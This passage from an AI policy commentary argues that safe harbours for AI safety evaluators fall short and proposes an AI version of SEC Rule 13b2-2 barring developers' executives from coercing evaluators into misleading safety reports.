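The proposal's many co-authors include people at METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit from the protection, so its details should be examined carefully. But evaluators also know best which threats worry them.

Safe harbours protect against lawsuits and loss of account access. They would not have helped the evaluator who received the email, because her coercer threatened to publish something unrelated to her research methods. A version of Rule 13b2-2 for AI would be closer to what she needs. It would forbid a developer's executives, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing an evaluator when they should know that the pressure could make her report misleading. Lawmakers would have to define a misleading safety report, which is harder than defining misleading financial statements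 because AI evaluation has fewer agreed standards. They could also improve on Rule 13b2-2 by protecting evaluators on a developer's own staff and by letting evaluators sue without waiting for a regulator to act.
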